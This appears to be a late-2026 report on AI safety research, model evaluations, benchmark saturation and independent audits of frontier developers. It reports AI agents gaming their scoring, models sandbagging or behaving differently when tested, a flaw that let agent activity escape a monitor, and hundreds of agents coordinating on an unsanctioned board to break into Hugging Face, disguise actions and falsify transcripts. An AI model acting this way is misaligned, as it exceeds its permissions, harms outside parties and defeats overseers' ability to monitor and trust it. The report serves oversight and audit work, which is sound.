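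The method took 15 months to reach customers and had begun to lose value within two years of its release. Pachocki reports that by September 2026 OpenAI could rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by combining it with monitors that read a model's internal activity.

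Chain-of-thought monitoring was unusually easy to put into practice because it was a by-product of a commercial advance and the company building the product wanted to use it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training, took longer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which relied on the technique, in November 2022.

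Weak-to-strong supervision, published in 2023, has not made the same move from research to commercial use. In 2026 Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's systems for training commercial models. The gain was half a point, which could be noise. The method depended on the strong model's preferences between two answers, and in the commercial setting these were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes.

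The team suspects that it drew out those preferences badly, because it asked the model only for a one-letter choice between two answers and didn't let it reason first. The failure may therefore be temporary, but it shows why access to full-scale models matters so much. Someone with two small downloadable models would have seen this method reach a PGR of 0.78 and could not have discovered that it brought no clear gain at full scale.

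### Whether AI can speed up safety research

If safety research is short of people more than anything else, AI agents that do research could relieve the shortage. They could also speed up the development of more capable models, which safety researchers would then have to understand. Which effect is larger depends on what the agents are good at.

OpenAI published its latest measurements on 18 November 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work made a large difference. Agents failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model, according to Udinmwen's *AI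 agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

Part of the rise may come from better delegation, because researchers changed the mix of tasks they handed over. Suppose they delegated only training-run checks, which succeeded 79% of the time, and inference coding, which succeeded 25% of the time. If checks went from none of the tasks to 39% of them, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the real increase came from the change in tasks.

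OpenAI's staff clearly find the agents useful. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. Interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

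Evidence that all this speeds up AI development comes from Anthropic. With unusually close access to the company, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This claim is broader than METR's estimate, because progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to vaguer ones. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's explanation for the acceleration.

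There is a good case that safety research will gain as much from automation as capabilities research will. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong experiment cost about $22 an hour each, far less than a specialist, and the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of trained people. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a poor sense of which ideas are worth trying, although the agents did much worse when the researchers did not start each one in a different direction.

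Their judgement also seems to be improving. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended then compared these suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. The test favours the AI because Anthropic chose moments when the human choice could have been better, so the improvement between models is more informative than either percentage.

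The first argument against is that most alignment problems have no single score that agents can try to raise. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has one. The company says that alignment research often involves fuzzier problems than capability research does, and Pachocki observes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

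A simple formula shows how this could widen the gap. If agents can do a fraction p of the work and do it s times as fast as people, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents work ten times as fast and can take on 80% of capability work but only 50% of safety work, capability research goes 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times as fast. Safety researchers would achieve more than before but still fall further behind. The percentages are invented, but OpenAI does expect the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and limit the pace. If weak-to-strong methods one day let agents judge fuzzier work reliably, agents could take on a larger share of safety work, and the difference in speed would shrink.

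Agents can also exploit the way they are scored. In one mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. In a coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against tests. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Limiting how often agents could submit results helped only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can improve without cheating. People still have to design these measures, and a mistake in the design can make a useless safety method look like a breakthrough.

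At present there is more evidence against safety research keeping pace than for it. METR measured faster progress in capability, while the clearest example of faster safety research concerns one problem chosen to suit automation. The one method that the team tried at commercial scale brought no clear gain. OpenAI says that it cannot assume safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Its September figures sort agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, but do not separate safety research from the rest. If companies published the success rate and spending for safety tasks separately, outsiders could begin to see whether agents help safety research more or less than capability research.

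## How model tests are built and how soon they expire

Developers and governments rely partly on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, to decide whether a model is safe to release. Testers use benchmarks as well as red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the model. Both take a lot of work to prepare, and a stronger model can make them obsolete within months.

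### From a feared harm to a release decision

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an inexperienced criminal break into company networks. It first has to define the risk precisely enough to test. Many developers use threat modelling, working out step by step how a harm could happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says Meta does this to anticipate misuse of its models. Tests will not cover a risk that nobody thinks of at this stage. The developer in this example might conclude that inexperienced criminals can already find targets but cannot turn a software flaw into a working attack, and so decide to test whether the model can do that.

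Next, the developer needs tasks that require the skill and that it can score, such as 100 practice systems with known flaws. Good tasks take months to make. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that designers handcrafted hundreds of game environments for ARC-AGI-3, the nonprofit's benchmark of puzzle games. ARC Prize published lessons from the first 30 days of a preview in August 2025 and launched the full benchmark on 25 March 2026, so the last stage alone took about eight months. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation dropped or revised environments that people found too difficult, and that at least two people beat each one it kept. Tests of dangerous skills pose an extra problem, because a realistic task may require the model to do part of the dangerous work.

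A test score can't guide a decision until someone has set the threshold that would change it. For example, the developer might commit in advance to offering the model only to vetted security firms if it breaks into more than 20 of the 100 systems. Bengio and colleagues call this an if-then commitment, and several developers have included such commitments in their safety frameworks. Some companies instead consider marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the danger from existing models. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with the last one on the market, many small increases can add up to a large rise in total risk.

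Testers then try to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A criminal will give the model tools, time and good instructions, so a test without them understates the danger. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, because the software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. If this had been a hacking test, anyone who relied on the official score would have badly underestimated the model.

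Running a test can be expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve runs of one model, at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two setups. The runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, and roughly $359,000 in total. Human players received $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Red-teaming results also vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it gets and which tools the model can use.

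A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to elicit it. A model can also score zero on a test of misbehaviour and still misbehave occasionally. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. The test was ready within about two months of the incident, which is quick. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in commercial use, overstepped 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. How much a zero proves depends on the number of trials. A model that oversteps once in a hundred tasks would still complete 300 independent trials without overstepping about one time in twenty, and over a million real tasks it would overstep about 10,000 times.

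The last step is the decision on release. In 2025, tests of whether models could help with biological weapons were often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues wrote in October of that year that companies could neither prove that their models were dangerous nor rule it out. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with stronger protections, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same with their own models. This may have been the right choice each time, but no established procedure lets anyone check a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before a release.

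### How ARC-AGI-3 wore out in five months

A benchmark is saturated when many models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Benchmarks have saturated faster than specialists expected. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts estimated a 50% chance that models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark.

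ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to resist this. Players get no instructions, rules or stated goal, and must work out by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning. The score also depends on efficiency, which ARC Prize measures against the number of actions a typical successful human player took on each level. About 500 members of the public provided the comparison. People can solve every game, but no frontier model reached 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

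OpenAI's models show how quickly that changed. The 70.3% in the last row comes from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), which quotes ARC Prize.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | All frontier models at launch | under 1% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
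| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to choose what to write in its notes. The adapted setup adds features from the model's own developer that preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. These features made more difference than extra reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, 34 points higher than at maximum reasoning effort in the standard one.

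Many news reports compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. The like-for-like rise was still large, from 7.8% to 62.7% in 55 days. The choice of setup can also reverse a ranking. ARC Prize's *Results* puts GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, but in the standard setup Fable 5.2 leads by 79% to 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

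ARC Prize will now report both figures. The standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, and scores on it still have some room to rise. For a safety test the adapted setup is usually the better guide, because an attacker will use whatever features are available. With the adapted setup, ARC-AGI-3 lasted 161 days, less time than its final stage of preparation had taken. Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, lasted longer. It launched in March 2025, and that December the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%.

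A benchmark can remain useful for weaker models after the strongest ones reach the maximum score. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10% in September and a DeepSeek model at 6% in October. But governments and auditors worry most about the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A low score on that test would once have been a reason to think a model's hacking skills were limited. Now that a model has scored 100%, the test cannot show whether the next one is more dangerous.

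Benchmarks can also lose their value if their questions leak into a model's training data, because the model may memorise the answers and score well without having the skill. Most developers don't track or disclose such leaks. ARC Prize publishes record scores only for tasks that it keeps from the public, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains, and one of its task sets is fully private. However, outsiders cannot check hidden questions for errors.

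### When a test does not resemble real use

Even a new test that has not leaked may be a poor predictor of how a model performs after release. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to make extensive fixes, including to its documentation and formatting, before a real project could use it. The automated test had measured only whether the code ran. In a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous responses.

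Testers often write questions that ordinary people would not ask. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether 17 text models and 6 speech models disclose that they are AI. When the situation was ambiguous, only 31% of people asked directly whether they were talking to an AI, and their questions were far more varied than machine-generated ones. Wording and context affected disclosure more than the choice of model. A test that used one direct question could therefore have produced a clear ranking of the models but a misleading picture of how all of them behave with the public.

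Tidy test conditions tend to make a model look more useful than it is, because real work has missing information and interruptions. They can also make it look safer than it is, because users will try things that the testers did not think of. In some experiments, simply rewording a harmful request was enough to get it past a model's safety training. Tests that imitate real work more closely help with the first problem, but no list of tasks can cover every use of a general-purpose model.

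### Testing only the finished model

Many tests take place after a model is trained and shortly before its release. Acting on a serious finding at that point is expensive. The developer can retrain the model, add safeguards or postpone the launch, but a delay may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. By then, the developer's staff may also have been using the model for weeks. Tests need safeguards too, because they involve using the model. The agents responsible for the Hugging Face break-in carried it out during an evaluation.

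Testing partly trained versions would give earlier warning, but it cannot replace the final test because some abilities appear abruptly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. An early version that fails a hacking test may pass it a few weeks later, after more training or with a better prompt.

A test just before release can also be too early. OpenAI published its tripled score for GPT-5.6 Sol 20 days after ARC Prize's date for the official result, and the gain came from different settings on the same model. A developer that tests once and then improves the surrounding software is relying on results for a weaker system than the one its customers have. It would need to repeat the important tests whenever it changes the model, the tools, the settings or the amount of computing power.

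### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In tests by outside researchers, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that a task might be a test. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their deployment. Tests could therefore miss bad conduct in a model that behaves well only when observed, or a dangerous skill in a model that underperforms. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly find loopholes that let them score well without doing the task.

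These findings come mostly from laboratories, and nobody knows how often such behaviour has distorted a real release decision. Evaluators have tried to design tests that reduce it. Early results are better, but the behaviour still occurs, and penalising it can teach a model to evade its monitors.

A related ability is recognising who is asking. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent user. The study used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from outside AI, and invented members of the American public. Claude models had to predict their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chances of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline requests,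 with about 100 items per task for each identity. The correct response never depended on the user, so any consistent difference from the results for the general public was a reaction to the person.

The average differences were small. With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. It rated its chances on hard problems 1.5 points lower and gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It reasoned 4 points more often on the dilemmas and 10 points more often on the borderline requests, but refused about as often as with anyone else. Invented colleagues at the same organisations produced weaker shifts in the same direction, so the effect comes partly from the employer but more from the name.

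Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points and it reasoned 25 points more often. The team then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 models, and in 16 the drop was statistically significant.

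Newer models generally mention the user's identity less often in their written reasoning, even though it still changes their behaviour. Z.ai's older GLM-4.6 mentioned it in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, compared with under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Leaving the user's identity out of the reasoning further weakens chain-of-thought monitoring, because a monitor that reads the reasoning has nothing to flag.

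The study shows that the effect exists, but it is a poor guide to how common the effect is. Zhong and colleagues expanded the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and left out several that had not, mostly ones with more objective answers. They mainly measured models' self-reports and their answers to fixed prompts, and did not test performance on critical work. The people who cause the largest shifts also vary by model, and Askell ranked only 45th on GLM-5.2. A shift of 1.5 points will rarely move a model across a release threshold. The more serious worry is that many alignment tests use invented names and companies, so they would miss any behaviour that depends on a real one.

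Researchers disagree about the remedy. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies and wants to sample what a model does when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples cannot reveal new problems before they happen. This is a sound reason not to rely on samples alone, but records of ordinary use are still one of the few ways to find out whether a model that behaves well in tests also does so outside them.

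### What has improved since 2021

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that reliable testing before deployment has become harder, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected until a model is in use. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, and the Transluce results since then suggest the same. Bengio and colleagues still treat testing as one layer of protection among several, and they describe a new "evaluation science" that aims to make test results better predict real performance.

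Testing methods have improved a good deal since 2021, when Whittlestone and Clark's proposal used ImageNet as its example. ImageNet scored single labels for single pictures. Testers can now give an agent a whole software project and measure its ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. In 2025 the best agents could complete tasks of about 30 minutes at an 80% success rate, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. This scale has no maximum score, so it cannot saturate as a percentage does, but testers can still run out of tasks. To extend the scale to a week, they have to write week-long tasks and pay specialists to spend a week on each, so every extension takes longer than the last. The tasks are also neater than real projects, which often involve incomplete information and several people or agents.

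Comparisons with people have become more careful too. ARC Prize had two people try the private tasks of its first benchmark, and between two and ten members of the public try each task in the second. Roughly 500 people played ARC-AGI-3, so ARC Prize can now compare a model with a typical person as well as show that a task is solvable.

Shared testing software lets outsiders rerun a test on a new model without rebuilding it, so they can test the model sooner. Transluce built its study on Inspect, an open-source testing tool from AISI, and ARC Prize publishes its own testing code and rules. Sharing the software does not make a test more valid, because any flaws in the test remain when someone reruns it.

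Developers also publish more about their results, often in a system card, a document that describes how they trained and tested a model. Outside testers can be even more open. Transluce put the transcripts of its runs online, and ARC Prize gives a score and a cost for every level of effort. That detail let readers see that the two figures in the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% came from different setups. Developers' internal evaluations are harder to check because much of what developers learn from them remains unpublished.

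## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

Outsiders can check a developer's unpublished results only if the developer lets them see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as an outside check that uses non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with outside standards. Tests that anyone could run through a customer account do not qualify, nor do a developer's reviews of its own work, because those reviewers answer to a company that gains from releasing the model.

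### How an audit runs

Suppose a developer claims to monitor everything its internal AI agents do. The auditor and the developer first agree on which agents and months the audit will cover, and whether the auditor will also check that employees act on the monitor's warnings.

An audit with too narrow a scope can produce a finding that is true but misleading, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might examine a well-controlled public product and never see a research model with wider permissions. The company might later change a filter or add a tool, so the audited version is no longer the one in use. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out in small steps as an agent. A company can also secure its public service but leave its model weights, the numbers that make up a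 trained model, open to theft. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

The auditor also needs criteria, which can come from the company's own safety policy, the law or industry best practice. A company's own policy is easy to apply, but a company whose policy promises little will pass easily.

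The developer then grants access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model requests and read its output. Grey-box access lets the auditor examine part of the model's internal workings, and white-box access all of them, including the weights. To check a claim about monitoring, the auditor also needs activity logs, the rules for raising an alarm and interviews with the people who respond. Developers have reason to be careful about what they share. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

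When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Documents that predate the audit are usually the most trustworthy of these, because nobody wrote them for the auditor. In a more demanding audit, the auditor also runs its own tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, describes an example from March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. One could make the system mislabel an agent's activity, which would then probably escape monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

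An auditor's findings should state the assumptions behind them. Brundage and colleagues want a finding to expire automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. They want auditors to review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, investigate each major release or serious incident separately, and use automated tools to monitor settings that change daily. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

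Before publication, the company reads the draft. It can correct mistakes and ask the auditor to remove trade secrets or details that would help attackers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers, METR wrote each one a private report. After the developers approved the non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public version. An audit's independence is most at risk during company review, because a company can use its right to protect trade secrets to hide an embarrassing finding.

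### Four levels of assurance

An audit's reliability depends largely on what the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to versions of one system, some internal information | The system examined has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
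| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across departments | The company did what it said in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | The company has no major undisclosed training runs or serious safety gaps | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
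| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, verified hardware, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

If a developer claims to monitor its agents, an AAL-1 auditor might report that the monitor caught most of the test attacks in a three-week trial. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's own tests, check how employees responded to a sample of real warnings, and confirm that the tested version was the one in use. Both auditors would assume that the developer was not deliberately deceiving them.

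An AAL-3 auditor would follow the monitor for years and also look for agents the company had not disclosed. At AAL-4, the auditor would also check whether anyone had tampered with the records or the chips. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, and they borrow ideas for it from arms control.

The paper describes AAL-1 as the highest level that audits had reached by the end of 2025, and counts METR's review of Anthropic's risk report among the first to reach it. Most outside evaluators had no more access to the models than a customer would. They tested a model once, and companies often updated it without asking them to test it again. They rarely examined safeguards, management or safety culture. They usually worked under confidential contracts, and they depended on the companies' goodwill for access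 and sometimes for funding.

The two highest levels are not yet feasible because they depend on immature technology as well as on wider access. One requirement of AAL-3 is compute accounting, which means tracking a company's computing power to see whether all of it went where the company says. If a developer has C chip-days available in a month and the auditor can verify the use of U chip-days, then

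hidden use ≤ C − U

Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 3 million chip-days, and the auditor verifies 95% of their use. The other 150,000 chip-days are enough to run 5,000 chips all month. The auditor could rule out a larger secret training run but not one of that size.

AAL-4 would also require tamper-evident logs and hardware that can generate proof of what it has been running. A related technology lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. It has worked in trials with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

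In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another, broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. The last significant attack took place on 13 July, and OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, 44 days after that attack. This was shorter than the average gap between releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

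Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the work in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend only two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first so it could answer questions about how it had selected the data and then so it could provide a more complete set.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to hide what they did. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded similar behaviour during training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned remedies. METR could therefore establish much of what the agents did, but not how training had produced the behaviour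 or whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. According to The Decoder, METR says that a thorough investigation of this kind requires being able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents, neither of which it could do here.

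The investigators had AI agents do much of the reading because there were too many records for people to read in full. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Even a transcript of one million tokens would contain roughly 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That amount is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

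METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Because of a flaw in the benchmark, many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. They joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

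These findings improved as OpenAI supplied more data. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have seen less than a quarter of the final set. They later checked how complete the larger set was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

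METR acknowledges the risks of relying on AI to read the logs. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice the missing data, and they expect that other errors remain. Their agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check closely.

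The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were examining. One agent in the incident had disguised a malicious act with an innocent description, and the AI-written summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the act.

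The analysis may also be unreliable because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that analysed the records, had taken part in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying about the evidence but is not confident that it would have caught such a lie. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The broad findings are still fairly secure because the investigators could compare messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, but METR's descriptions of what individual agents were thinking are less certain.

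OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the cases marked in the text.

### Evaluators move inside the companies

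The break-in strengthened the case for letting outsiders examine models long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished product could not have caught the behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may recognise when it is being tested. An evaluator inside the company can observe those procedures directly. They can also study records of ordinary internal use, much like the sampling that the auditor Maurice Chiodo recommends.

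Other industries, including nuclear power, banking and meat production, have long used resident or visiting inspectors. Charnock and colleagues argue that bringing evaluators into the building can make sensitive material safer to share, because the company can supply the computers, log what visitors look at and check what they take away. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, work in lockable offices inside the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems.

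Developers take on some risk too. Evaluators may learn trade secrets or find something embarrassing, and a court can order the release of what they write. An American court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While evaluations remain voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by refusing them. But undetected weaknesses also harm developers, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident temporarily slowed its model development.

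By mid-September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling for a slowdown in AI development. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication.

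Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to its own employees' and compared them to resident bank examiners. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. The details of each agreement come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the OpenAI and Apollo passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

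| Evaluator and host | Team and length | Main subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Whether Anthropic follows its stated safety practices | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly resist their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
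| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; strength of its monitors | Independent, with redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report; nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

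The biggest difference is access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning, and see selected tests and a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI decides whether it gets more. METR has more freedom within a narrower area, since it can set its own priorities for the training run it is studying. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under an accord with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge.

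OpenAI also has more control over what the public learns. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, although such a model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule prevents Apollo from presenting a casual remark as fact, but it could delay or block a warning from an employee whose managers dispute it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

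### Measured against proposed conditions

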